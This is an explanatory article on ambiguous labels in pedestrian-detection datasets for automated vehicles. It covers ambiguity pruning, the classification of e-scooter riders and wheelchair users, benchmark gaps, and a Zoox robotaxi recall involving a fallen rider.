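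Schwirten and colleagues call an example ambiguous if annotators would disagree about it because the image does not determine its label. They attribute ambiguity to poor visibility and to gaps between class definitions, such as the one between pedestrian and rider. They test whether removing the most ambiguous training examples improves a pedestrian detector.

They measure ambiguity from the answers of $n$ annotators to a yes-or-no question. If $n_{yes}$ of them say yes and $n_?$ say that they cannot tell, the ambiguity is

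$$\alpha = 1 - \gamma \cdot 2\left|\frac{n_{yes}}{n - n_?} - \frac{1}{2}\right|, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{n_?}{n}$$

and it is 1 if nobody gives a definite answer. Suppose that of ten annotators 7 say yes, 2 say no and 1 cannot tell. Then $\gamma$ is 0.9, the share of yes among definite answers is $7/9 \approx 0.778$, and

$$\alpha = 1 - 0.9 \times 2 \times 0.278 = 0.5$$

The formula looks more complicated than it is. With $n_{no}$ for the number who say no, it simplifies to

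$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{|n_{yes} - n_{no}|}{n}$$

so only the margin between yes and no counts. Five yes answers and five "cannot tell" also give 0.5, although nobody in that group thinks the answer is no. And if all ten say no, the ambiguity is 0. An object that everyone recognises as a dustbin would therefore survive the pruning, even if the dataset wrongly labels it a pedestrian.

The experiment used EuroCity Persons, a large benchmark of street scenes from European cities. Its test labels are not public, so Schwirten and colleagues tested on the published validation set. Their detector, taken from a published collection called Pedestron, was a Cascade R-CNN, a network that proposes boxes and refines them in stages. To save time, they gave it a lighter image-processing network, MobileNetV2, and trained each version for 50 epochs (passes through the data), which took about four days. Training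 for another 100 epochs improved the results slightly but did not change the comparison between versions.

One version was trained on all the training data, and the other on the data without examples scoring 0.65 or more. If 20 annotators all give definite answers, that threshold removes a person on whom they split 13 to 7 and keeps one on whom they split 14 to 6. Both versions were then tested on the full test set, a version of it pruned at 0.65 and another pruned at 0.5. In the published results, the 0.5 threshold, which is exactly the score in the ten-annotator example above, was used only for testing.

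### What the annotators were asked

These scores are based on whether the object is a human being, not on whether the person is a pedestrian or a rider. A cyclist whose feet are hidden behind a parked car is obviously human, so she scores close to 0 and stays in the data, even though annotators might disagree about her class. The paper describes a real problem with the one-foot rule, but its experiment tests only what happens when developers remove people who are hard to see.

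A crowd answered the question for only part of EuroCity Persons. The dataset comes with a single label per object, so Schwirten and colleagues used a model that estimates how a crowd would have answered. Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) built the model in *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity*, using 32,711 boxes from 5,077 of the dataset's daylight images. For each box, 20 people on an online gaming platform answered "yes", "no" or "can't solve" in return for in-game currency.

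On 3,473 test boxes, the model's preferred answer matched the crowd's most common one 91.8% of the time, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 83%. The model found only 55% of the 290 boxes that the crowd most often marked "can't solve", which matter most for pruning. It also tended to overestimate ambiguity, so a cut at 0.65 probably removed some people that real annotators would have agreed on fairly well.

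Klugmann and colleagues also score ambiguity with a different formula, which gives more weight to "can't solve" answers. In the example with 7, 2 and 1 votes, it gives about 0.65 instead of 0.5. A guide that sets an ambiguity threshold therefore also has to state the formula.

### Does pruning make a car safer?

The experiment's main score was the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-detection rates, so lower is better. The detector trained on pruned data scored better on people who were up to 40% hidden and worse on those who were 40% to 80% hidden. Its precision rose and its recall fell slightly, most of all among the heavily hidden people. Its F1 score, which balances precision against recall, rose.

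An F1 score can rise while the number of missed people rises too. Suppose that 1,000 people appear in a test set. Detector A finds 900 of them and makes 150 false detections, and detector B finds 890 and makes 100. B's F1 score is 0.894 against A's 0.878, although B misses ten more people. (These numbers are invented; only the direction matches the experiment.)

Schwirten and colleagues recommend pruning "especially for safety-critical applications", after developers have looked for sources of ambiguity in the guide, measured the ambiguity and inspected examples at several thresholds. There is a decent case for this. They examined the detector's errors and found that ambiguous training examples contributed to false detections. False detections can make a vehicle less safe, as when Uber delayed emergency braking by a second because of false alarms. Pruning slightly reduced recall among clearly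 visible people, but developers could probably recover this loss by lowering the detector's confidence threshold. Because pruning improved the miss rate averaged over the same false-detection rates, they could find more people without more false alarms than before.

That remedy does not work for heavily hidden people, because for them the averaged miss rate itself got worse. The more hidden a person is, the more ambiguous the example tends to be, so pruning removes hidden people disproportionately. Schwirten and colleagues warn about this and suggest collecting more such examples or generating variations of them during training. This matters because someone stepping out from between two parked vans is mostly hidden at first and leaves the car the least time to brake. If a safety requirement sets one recall figure for all pedestrians, the pruned detector could meet it despite this loss. The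 requirement needs separate recall figures for different levels of occlusion, and a limit on false detections.

Pruning the test set is harder to defend, because it improved every score for both detectors though neither had changed. Developers who want to know how a system handles ambiguous people can report those results separately instead of removing them from the test set.

Deleting a person's label from the training data also leaves the person in the image. Schwirten and colleagues do not specify whether training then treated that part of the image as background, which would teach the detector to ignore half-hidden people. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with regions where annotators could not tell whether anyone was present. When they stopped training their detector to treat those regions as background, its miss rate on the Caltech pedestrian benchmark fell from 12.7% to 11.4%.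 Marking doubtful people as regions to ignore is therefore safer than deleting their labels, though the detector still learns nothing about hidden people from those regions.

### Two questions instead of one

A later experiment, reported in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), did ask annotators about the boundary between pedestrian and rider. It relabelled pedestrians in the KITTI benchmark and split "Is the object a pedestrian?" into two questions. Eleven annotators said whether the object was a real human, and eleven said what it was doing, with walking, running or standing as one answer and riding or driving as another. The share who saw a human, multiplied by the share who chose walking, running or standing, gives a probability that the box contains a pedestrian. If all eleven see a human and six of eleven think that the cyclist with hidden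 feet is standing or walking, her probability is $1 \times 6/11 \approx 0.55$, though she would not be ambiguous at all by the measure in *Ambiguous Annotations*.

Annotators spent about 38 seconds per box on the single question, which introduced several hundred errors when judged against the team's most careful labels. The two questions took 57 seconds and introduced far fewer errors. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the two questions, because they collect twice as many answers and the careful labels came from the same pair of questions. Still, asking two questions separates doubt about whether someone is there from doubt about what that person is doing, and a developer would handle those differently.

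*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often the second kind of doubt arises. It extended the work to four datasets, with at least eleven annotators for each object. In Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes, only 42 of 69,478 boxes ended in a tie between classes, and in KITTI 30 of 65,711. The ties included person against rider and car against van. These figures leave out close votes such as six to five, so close disagreement must be more common than they suggest. The Cityscapes ties alone amount to about one for every 80 images, so a car on a city street would meet one before long.

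Missing labels were far more common than wrong classes in that study. In KITTI, unlabelled objects equalled 57% of the original total, compared with 2.6% for wrong classes, although many of the missing objects were tiny or in areas that KITTI had deliberately left unlabelled. For the remaining ambiguous cases, Penquitt and colleagues want datasets to keep the annotators' split votes as "soft labels", so that a person can be labelled 55% pedestrian and 45% rider. This seems better than removing such examples, because it keeps them and records the annotators' doubt. In preliminary experiments, training on soft labels made the detectors' confidence match the annotators' votes only slightly better. The team attributes the small gain to training methods that still assume one right class per object.

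## Riders of e-scooters, skateboards and similar devices

Annotators sometimes disagree about how to classify a cyclist who has stopped at a red light, but an e-scooter rider has no settled class even while moving. The rider stands upright and looks like a pedestrian from a distance, yet may travel as fast as a bicycle. Rasch and Pai (2026) give this mismatch as a reason to separate e-scooter riders from pedestrians in *MicroVision*, a dataset of street images from Gothenburg, Sweden. Few other datasets separate them, and those datasets differ in how they classify e-scooter riders.

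### One rider, many labels

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, counts e-scooter riders as pedestrians in the data it publishes for researchers. The dataset's web page, *Perception*, lists boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, but no class for scooters. The supplement to *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025), a study of software that labels images by following written instructions, includes Waymo's labelling rules. Under these rules, bicycle riders are cyclists, while anyone riding a kick scooter (including an electric one), a Segway or a skateboard is a pedestrian, and one box encloses the rider and the device.

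According to the same study, Waymo's labels often break Waymo's rules, and the researchers had to pick out a subset of images that follow them precisely. The rule is therefore only a rough guide to how annotators treated any particular scooter rider. It also applies to a research dataset, so it doesn't establish which classes Waymo's robotaxis use on the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company's account of its safety tests, defines vulnerable road users as pedestrians and cyclists, so scooter riders would again have to fit into one group or the other.

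EuroCity Persons, the European benchmark from the pruning experiment, classes scooter users as riders. *InfraParis* (2023), a dataset of French street scenes, does too, but it defines "rider" more broadly as any human who uses a device to cover a distance. This includes people using skateboards, rollerblades, horses, and even road-cleaning vehicles and open-top cars. The dataset has object-detection boxes only for the class "person", so they give a detector no labelled examples of scooter riders.

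*Mixed Signals*, a lidar dataset from three vehicles and a roadside sensor unit, has a separate class called "Portable Personal Mobility Vehicle". Its published definitions put electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways in that class, and "scooters and mopeds" with the motorcycles, presumably meaning scooters with a seat. The instructions for annotators instead list Segways and mopeds under personal mobility, and plain "scooters" under motorcycles. An annotator following those instructions could reasonably have labelled an e-scooter as a motorcycle, even though the published definitions put it under personal mobility. The benchmark merges the ten classes into three (vehicles, bikes and pedestrians), so it doesn't score personal mobility vehicles separately.

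Some benchmarks leave open whether these riders count as pedestrians. The pedestrian part of TJU-DHD, a large Chinese dataset, ignores riders, and nuScenes does not score personal mobility devices. Scale AI offers customers two labels that both fit a skateboarder, "Pedestrian with Object" and "Wheeled Pedestrian".

These labeling choices make scores hard to compare. If developers train a detector on Waymo's labels and test it on EuroCity Persons, it will label scooter riders as pedestrians, and none of these detections will count as riders found. Developers can't tell from the final score alone whether the detector classified scooter riders as pedestrians or missed them entirely.

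### Where the law draws the line

Laws mostly classify these riders by whether their device has a motor. In California, someone on a human-powered kick scooter is a pedestrian. If the scooter has an electric motor, the California Vehicle Code classifies it as a "motorized scooter", limits it to 15 mph (24 km/h), bars it from pavements and gives its rider the rights and duties of a vehicle's driver. Germany makes much the same distinction. Its traffic regulations apply the rules for walkers to people on unpowered scooters and skates, while a 2019 regulation treats e-scooters with a top speed of 20 km/h or less as a special kind of motor vehicle that must be ridden on cycle paths or, where there are none, on the road. Arizona, by contrast, counts riders of motorised self-balancing devices as pedestrians.

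A perception system can't make much use of a distinction between motorised and unmotorised devices, because the motor is usually a small part inside a wheel, and a kick scooter and an e-scooter look much the same from 40 metres away.

People also do not always ride where the law allows. *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that researchers at California Polytechnic State University and the City of Santa Monica developed in 2018 to count people riding e-scooters on pavements. The city wanted the system to help enforce a ban on pavement riding, which suggests that some riders were ignoring the ban. A prediction module that assumed e-scooters would stay off the pavement because riding there is illegal would repeat Uber's mistake of assuming that people cross only where they are allowed to.

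SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies small powered vehicles in its 2019 standard J3194, which Rasch and Pai cite for the definition of "micromobility". The standard covers vehicles that weigh no more than 500 pounds (227 kg) and go no faster than 30 mph (48 km/h), and it excludes anything without a motor. The six types are powered bicycles, standing scooters, seated scooters, self-balancing boards, other boards, and skates. The standard also classifies each vehicle by weight, width, top speed and power source.

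The speed grades in J3194 have upper limits of 8, 20 and 30 mph. At those speeds a rider covers about 11, 27 and 40 metres in three seconds, so for an approaching car the speed grade matters more than the vehicle type. But the grade comes from the vehicle's specification, and a camera or radar can measure only the rider's current speed. J3194 also classifies only vehicles, so it leaves open whether a person standing on one is a pedestrian.

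### Three seconds at a crossing

In the city traffic that *nuScenes* recorded, pedestrians averaged 1.3 metres a second and bicycles 4 metres a second, excluding any that moved slower than half a metre a second. At those average speeds, a pedestrian travels about 4 metres in three seconds and a cyclist about 12. An e-scooter at 20 km/h travels about 17 metres in the same time.

Suppose that a footpath meets a road at a right angle, and a woman on an e-scooter comes along it at a steady 20 km/h, leaves the pavement and rides straight over the crossing. She is 15 metres from the strip of road that an approaching car will occupy. The car is 40 metres from the crossing at 50 km/h and will reach it in 2.9 seconds. The table shows what the car's software would predict if it knew her position and class and assumed a typical speed for that class. The last column gives the time left before impact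 when it would first predict a collision, if it kept updating her position but not the assumed speed. (The example is arithmetic and does not come from any real system.)

| Assumed class | Assumed speed | Predicted position when the car arrives | Time left at first warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.3 m/s | 11.3 m short of the car's path | 0.2 s |
| Cyclist | 4.0 m/s | 3.5 m short of the car's path | 0.6 s |
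| E-scooter rider | 5.6 m/s | In the car's path | 2.9 s |

Even if its brakes reached 7 metres per second squared instantly, the car would need about 14 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking one second before impact. The warning comes too late for that with either of the first two classes. Classifying her as a "cyclist" would not prevent the collision, although it looks like a near miss in the table.

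Real software measures speed from an object's tracking history, which removes most of the error. After tracking the rider for a second or so, it measures her speed as 5.6 metres a second however it classifies her. The class may still cause an error in her predicted direction. The ROS Index package assumes constant velocity for pedestrians, which gives the right prediction here even though "pedestrian" is arguably the wrong class. "Cyclist" suits her speed better, but the package's partial lane-following for cyclists could bend her predicted path along the road when she is in fact crossing it, much as Uber's software did with Elaine Herzberg.

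The tracker must recognise a scooter rider as the same person from one detection to the next. In Autoware, the limit on how far an object may move between detections depends on its class. At ten updates a second, a person walking moves 13 centimetres between updates and a scooter rider moves 56. If developers base the limit for pedestrians on walking speed, the tracker could treat each new detection of the rider as a new person and lose her movement history and speed.

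Measured speed is also little help when the rider changes direction. If she rides along the pavement parallel to the road and turns sharply onto the crossing, her past positions point the wrong way until the turn begins. The system then has to allow for where she could go, which is the best argument for a separate class. If a car assumed that everyone on the pavement could travel 17 metres in three seconds, it would have to crawl through any busy street, but if it assumed only 4 metres, it would underestimate how far she could go.

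A network trained on labels that mix riders with walkers is unlikely to learn to tell them apart by itself if it relies on the label. If one "pedestrian" in 21 is an e-scooter rider at 20 km/h (5.6 metres a second) and the rest are walkers, the average speed of the class rises only from 1.3 to 1.5 metres a second, still far below the rider's speed.

A separate class would still cover a wide range of behaviour. Gilroy and colleagues cite top speeds of up to 45 km/h for e-scooters. A rider at that speed covers 37 metres in three seconds, while a beginner at 8 km/h covers 7 metres. That spread is wider than the gap between the average walker and the average cyclist. A requirement for these riders should probably prioritise accurate speed measurement over correct classification.

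### Telling riders from walkers

Around 2020, ordinary person detectors could find many e-scooter riders but labelled them only as people. Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021), in *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*, added a second step to distinguish riders from other people. An existing network, YOLOv3, first put a box round each person. The program then made the box three times as wide and extended it downwards by a quarter of its height to include any scooter. A smaller network, MobileNetV2, classified the enlarged cut-out by whether it showed somebody riding. Toyota's safety research centre paid for the work.

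The team recorded 83 encounters with e-scooter riders from a car with six cameras. They trained the second network on 18,948 cropped images, half of which showed riders. On 2,497 new cropped images, the network missed 132 of 1,269 riders and mistook 97 of 1,228 other people for riders.

Results for the whole process were weaker. In 276 full images with 171 e-scooter riders, it correctly identified 127 riders (74%), labelled 13 as pedestrians and failed to detect 31. Being on a scooter doesn't seem to have made people harder to detect, though. YOLOv3 detected 82% of the riders in these images and only 63% of the other people, perhaps because the team had chosen scenes in which a rider came near the car.

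Apurv and colleagues had very few partly hidden riders in their data. Gilroy and colleagues therefore assembled 1,130 test images, 543 showing e-scooter riders and 587 showing pedestrians or cyclists, with between 0 and 99% of the person hidden. Many of the obstacles were pasted into the images. The earlier method classified only 43.9% of these images correctly. Labelling every image "not an e-scooter rider" would have scored 52%, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the method also had to find the person first.

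Gilroy and colleagues raised the figure to 59.9%, partly by using the shape of the box around each person to guess whether the legs were hidden. If the box was less than 2.5 times as tall as it was wide, their program treated the legs as hidden and extended the box downward to look for a scooter. This cannot recover a scooter that is completely out of sight. The board and wheels are lowest, so a parked car hides them first, leaving only a person standing upright visible above the bonnet.

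The much newer *MicroVision* dataset gives e-scooter riders their own class from the start. Rasch and Pai filmed Gothenburg between July 2024 and June 2025 while walking, cycling and riding an e-scooter. The dataset has 8,706 images with 34,866 labelled objects, including 17,032 pedestrians, 4,772 cyclists and 5,091 e-scooter riders. One box covers both the rider and the scooter. Riders keep their class while waiting at a traffic light or getting on. Someone pushing a scooter gets two labels, pedestrian and e-scooter.

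This avoids the flicker of the one-foot rule, and people seem able to apply it. Three annotators independently labelled 258 of the images. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.94 for e-scooter riders and 0.81 for pedestrians.

Rasch and Pai then trained three detectors and tested them on scenes that the detectors had not seen. They scored them by average precision, which combines precision and recall in one number up to 1 and here also rewards boxes that fit closely. The best detector overall, RF-DETR, got the following results:

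| Class | All sizes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.629 | 0.438 | 0.673 | 0.869 |
| Cyclist | 0.813 | 0.332 | 0.725 | 0.932 |
| E-scooter rider | 0.889 | 0.499 | 0.816 | 0.950 |

E-scooter riders had the highest score of all the classes, partly because many of the pedestrians were small figures in the background. But riders also scored higher than pedestrians of the same size. A visible scooter seems to make a person easier to recognise.

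The score for e-scooter riders fell to 0.499 when they appeared small in the image, as distant riders do. Another detector, YOLO11, scored 0.574 on these small figures. A driver-assistance or robotaxi system needs to classify riders while they are still far off, so these scores are the more relevant ones. The images were also taken from a handlebar or by hand, often on a cycle path, and most show daylight and good weather in one city. Rasch and Pai don't report how often a detector classified an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian. They also left out rarer devices such as monowheels, so the results don't cover riders on those.

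### A fallen rider beside a robotaxi

On the evening of 8 May 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, was heading south through San Francisco and slowing for a right turn while an e-scooter rider approached in the same direction in the kerb lane. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) reproduces Zoox's account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The robotaxi braked to a stop as the rider began to enter the junction. The rider hit its right rear side and fell to the ground next to it. The robotaxi then moved off, completed the turn and stopped a short distance down the other street.

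It did not touch the rider again. The rider walked the scooter to the pavement, reported a chipped tooth and jaw pain, declined medical attention and later rode away.

Other accounts understate the robotaxi's movement. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), submitted two weeks later, Zoox wrote only that the vehicle "started to move" without making contact. Carrier Management (2025) reported that it began to move and then stopped. Only the crash report mentions a completed right turn, towards the side on which the rider had presumably fallen.

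Zoox said in the recall filing that the defect could occur when a vehicle was stationary, about to set off or moving at less than 0.5 metres a second (1.8 km/h), and a person was lying at certain places right beside it. The vehicle might then set off "without continuing to detect" that person. The wording suggests that the software could detect the person at first and then lose them. Zoox considered this highly unlikely at higher speeds. It added that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but did not explain why that system had not kept this robotaxi from moving off.

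Zoox's filing defined the defect in terms of a "vulnerable road user", a class that covers the rider both before and after the fall, and did not attribute the defect to a wrong class. Narrower classes might not cover both. *MicroVision* defines an e-scooter rider as a person travelling with a scooter, and a pedestrian as someone walking or sitting who is not on a vehicle. *InfraParis* describes a "person" as someone who walks, stands or sits. Somebody lying in the road beside a scooter fits none of these descriptions, although that person had a clear class a moment earlier. If a tracker needs a class to continue a track, a fall is a likely time for it to lose the track.

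Zoox suspended its driverless service after the collision, and by 15 May it had found the cause and written new software. It installed the update on 21 May on all the vehicles it was using on public roads, and resumed operations. Knobloch noted in *Amazon subsidiary Zoox* that the recall, which covered 270 vehicles, was the company's second within a few weeks. The filing describes the remedy only as an update that addresses the issue. According to Carrier Management, the update was meant to improve the tracking of nearby pedestrians and to prevent the vehicle from moving when someone is close. Neither account makes clear whether Zoox changed the detection, the tracker's memory or the rule for setting off, and neither gives test results.

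A rule for setting off would be the most robust of these. If the system detects a person beside a stationary car and then loses them, it can keep the car still until it has evidence that they have left. The missing detection would not count as evidence. The system does not need to know whether the person was walking or riding.

A false detection also does much less harm when the vehicle is stationary than when it is moving. An earlier Zoox recall involved the opposite error. According to a chronology published by NHTSA, a Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco braked unnecessarily hard in April 2024 because it wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle overtaking between lanes. The motorcycle then ran into the back of it. A stationary robotaxi that waits for a person who has already gone holds up traffic, but it doesn't brake suddenly in front of anyone.

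Tests that count collisions can overlook this kind of failure. In its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo excludes from the count any contact that occurs while the automated vehicle is stationary, reasoning that the attentive human driver it uses as a benchmark would have had the same outcome. That is reasonable for the first contact in San Francisco, which Zoox's robotaxi could hardly have avoided once it had stopped. But the robotaxi then set off beside the fallen rider without further contact, so a collision count would have missed the failure. A test for this failure needs to place a dummy on the ground next to a stationary car and require the car to remain stationary.

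## Wheelchair users

The legal status of wheelchair users is clearer than that of e-scooter riders. The European agreement of 1971 treats people in wheelchairs as pedestrians if they propel themselves or move at walking pace, and Arizona law also counts most of them as pedestrians. Labelling guides are much less consistent. EuroCity Persons labels wheelchair users as a kind of rider, Scale AI's rules label them "Pedestrian with Object", and nuScenes gives them a separate class. The benchmark built on nuScenes excludes that class, so a good score on it doesn't show that a detector can find someone in a wheelchair.

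### From 23 classes to 10

nuScenes consists of 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Annotators drew boxes round the objects in two frames per second and sorted them into 23 classes. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card (a standard summary sheet for a dataset), gives the number of boxes in each class. Seven classes have names that begin with "human.pedestrian", and wheelchairs are among them, so whoever designed the labels apparently saw a wheelchair user as a kind of pedestrian.

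| Class | Boxes | Class in the detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | Void |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | Void |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | Void |

A void class is one that annotators labelled but the benchmark does not score. *nuScenes* merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten classes to detect.

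Rarity alone can't explain which classes were kept. Construction workers, children and police officers all fell below the threshold of 10,000 boxes, and police officers had only 224 more boxes than wheelchairs. These classes stayed in because the developers judged them similar enough to other pedestrians to merge, but they evidently did not judge wheelchair users that way. Their idea of similarity is hard to follow elsewhere too. They merged 1,820 bendy buses with the rigid ones, but made 638 police vehicles void instead of counting them as cars. The class for objects that people push or pull also became void, although its 24,605 boxes put it well over the threshold.

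Wheelchair users may have been left out of the merged pedestrian class because of the shape of their boxes. A box around a seated person and a chair is lower and longer than one around a standing person, and the benchmark scores how well a detector estimates an object's size. But the class has about 220,000 boxes, so adding the 503 wheelchair boxes would have enlarged it by only 0.23%, too little to change any average noticeably.

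The data card lists disabled adults among the people the dataset may show, with a comment that wheelchair use is "not explicitly categorized", but its table counts the 503 boxes. A developer who relied on the comment would not know that the labels exist.

### What happens to a detector that finds them

If a detector reports one of these wheelchair users as a pedestrian, the benchmark has no pedestrian at that spot to match it, so it will count a false detection unless the scoring software makes an exception. *nuScenes* mentions an exception for bicycle racks, where annotators did not label each bicycle, but none for wheelchairs. Without one, finding wheelchair users lowers a detector's precision, though only slightly. A detector that found everybody would still have 99.8% precision.

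The effect on training is probably worse, because a detector usually learns to treat unlisted objects as background. When the nuScenes developers trained PointPillars, a lidar detector, they dealt with this problem for bicycle racks by deleting every laser return from inside a rack. They describe no such step for wheelchairs, so PointPillars presumably learned to ignore wheelchair users.

Anyone who trains on nuScenes can avoid this by first adding the wheelchair boxes to the pedestrian class. That helps training more than scoring, because a detector that missed all 503 wheelchair boxes and found everyone else would still have a recall of 99.8% for the enlarged class. A safety requirement needs a separate recall figure for wheelchair users, which developers can calculate only if the test data keep the separate label.

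### Counting wheelchair users in six datasets

Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the University of Alcalá, looked at how scarce wheelchair users are in driving data generally. For *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, five annotators labelled more than 90,000 people in six existing datasets. They recorded each person's apparent age, sex and skin tone, whether the person was in a group, and the means of transport, with "wheelchair" and "pedestrian" as separate options.

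The team left out anyone whose bounding box covered fewer than 6,000 pixels, because annotators could not judge sex or skin tone in smaller figures. The limit is a box of about 55 by 110 pixels, although the paper gives 173 by 346, which has ten times the area. Distant people are therefore mostly missing from the results.

| Dataset | People the team planned to label | Wheelchair users | Means of transport unknown |
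|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,000 | 0 | 2.99% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | 6,000 | 0 | 1.99% |
| CityPersons | 6,000 | 0.05% | 3.94% |
| EuroCity Persons | 42,000 | 0.09% | 5.88% |
| BDD100K | 10,000 | 0.08% | 5.61% |
| nuImages | 25,000 | 0.04% | 2.03% |

The paper's summary correctly puts wheelchair users at less than 1%, but their estimated share is much smaller. Multiplying the shares by the planned numbers gives about 59 wheelchair users among 90,000 people, or roughly 0.07%, with 38 of them in EuroCity Persons. nuImages, a companion to nuScenes published in 2020, kept a label for wheelchairs, but by this estimate the audit found only about ten wheelchair users in it.

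These shares are rough. In EuroCity Persons, annotators could not tell how 5.88% of people were travelling. If one in 50 of those people was in a wheelchair, the true share of wheelchair users was more than double the reported one. The audit did not compare the datasets with a count of people on the same streets, so it does not show that they undercount wheelchair users. Whether or not they do, a detector has few examples of wheelchair users to learn from.

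To check the annotators' reliability, the team had all five label the same 5,400 people after a joint training session. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works for any number of annotators and compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from chance. For means of transport these were 95.0% and 68.8%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.950 - 0.688}{1 - 0.688} \approx 0.84$$

That score is high, but it mostly reflects how well the annotators told walkers from cyclists. At the shares in the table, only three or four of the 5,400 people would have been wheelchair users, so the score provides almost no information about them.

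### Too few people for a test

Small numbers also limit what a test can prove. If a detector misses a share $m$ of all wheelchair users, the chance that it nevertheless finds every one of $n$ unrelated people is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect result:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A detector that found all 59 people in the audit could still miss 5% of wheelchair users in general. If it were tested only on the ten in nuImages and found them all, its miss rate could still be 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires testing about 300 people with no misses.

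The 503 boxes in nuScenes may not be enough, because they show the same people many times. Someone who stays in view for a whole scene gets about 40 boxes, so they could come from as few as 13 people. A detector that found all 13 could still have a true miss rate of up to 21%.

Detectors probably do worse on wheelchair users because the data contain so few of them, but Fernández Llorca and colleagues only labelled people in their audit and left the testing of detectors for later work. The earlier studies of driving data that they review compared people by sex, age or skin tone. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors for differences by gender, age and skin tone in various light and weather conditions, but not by use of mobility aids. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019), a Microsoft Research position paper by Guo, Kamar and colleagues, presented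 the risks of AI for disabled people as hypotheses that still needed data.

Gathering enough data on wheelchair users need not take very long. nuScenes contains about five and a half hours of driving. At the same rate of encounters, 110 hours would yield the 10,000 wheelchair boxes that the developers required. Labelling all 110 hours would be expensive, but annotators could label only the scenes in which a wheelchair user appears.

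In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a policy brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, Moura (2022) wants datasets to show many kinds of disability, but warns that disabled people already face excessive surveillance and that data about their disabilities can expose them to discrimination. Moura also wants standards to stop developers from substituting synthetic data, such as computer-generated images, for better data about real people. Synthetic images could still help in training, because they can show a wheelchair from angles and in weather that nobody has filmed. They are less suitable for testing, because a simulated person moves only in the ways a programmer thought of.

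The label "wheelchair user" covers people who push the wheels by hand, people in motorized chairs, and people pushed by someone walking behind. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) argues that disability differs from attributes such as age or gender because it takes such diverse forms and people adapt to it so differently. A dataset could contain thousands of bounding boxes around wheelchair users and still include nobody who moves in an unusual way.

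### The man who travels backwards

The best-known example of such a person comes from Jutta Treviranus of the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. Her *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!* (2017) describes a friend called Adam, who has cerebral palsy and propels his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He goes faster than most pedestrians, cranes his neck to see behind him, and follows a path that can seem erratic. At junctions, strangers who doubt that he is safe or sober sometimes grab the wheelchair, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus thought machines were unlikely to understand him any better.

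Moura reports a test in which a researcher gave a model images of a friend who propels herself backwards in a wheelchair with her feet and legs. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed through the junction, where it would have hit her. Moura calls this anecdotal evidence and cites an October 2018 blog post by Treviranus. The friend is a man in the 2017 article and a woman in the brief, so there may have been two friends, or someone may have changed a detail in the retelling.

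*Discussing the opportunities and challenges of smart city accessibility* (Swiatecki, 2019) reports on a South by Southwest talk by Megan Lawrence, who worked on accessibility at Microsoft. She said that autonomous vehicles in Toronto had run into people in wheelchairs because nobody had programmed the cars to recognise them as pedestrians. The report gives no date, company or victim for any such collision. Lawrence may have been repeating a garbled version of the test that Treviranus described, which also has a link to Toronto, but nothing in the report connects the two. Without better evidence, the collisions should not be counted as real events.

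The test is plausible, and Moura is right to call it anecdotal. The brief does not identify the model or give the number of images, and without those details nobody can repeat the test or tell whether the model resembled the software in a real car. The test justifies running a proper experiment, but it is weak evidence of how often automated vehicles fail to detect wheelchair users.

### Missed, or detected and mispredicted

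The story also combines two failures. The system did not recognise a person, and it indicated that the car should drive on. The first need not lead to the second, because a car should brake for any solid object in its path. The model may have detected nothing where she was, or it may have detected an object and predicted that it would be out of the way in time. Or the researcher may have tested software that only interprets images and has no separate obstacle detection, in which case the result is weak evidence about a car with lidar.

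Adam could defeat path prediction even if a car detected him perfectly. Suppose that he is crossing at 2 metres a second and is 5 metres from the strip of road that a car will occupy. The car is 40 metres away at 50 km/h, so it arrives in 2.9 seconds, by which time he will have covered 5.8 metres and be in front of it. Software that assumed the average walking speed in nuScenes, 1.3 metres a second, would expect him to be more than a metre short of the car's path. Software that took the direction he faces as the direction he is going would expect him to move away from the car altogether. (These figures are invented for illustration, apart from the walking speed.)

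Measuring his movement avoids both mistakes, as it does for e-scooter riders. Facing direction is also a poor guide when estimated from camera images. *nuScenes* reports that MonoDIS, an early camera-only detector, misjudged the direction pedestrians were facing by 73 degrees on average, compared with 90 for random guessing. Its average error in their velocity was 0.89 metres a second, about two thirds of walking speed. The lidar detector PointPillars did much better, with errors of 21 degrees and 0.25 metres a second.

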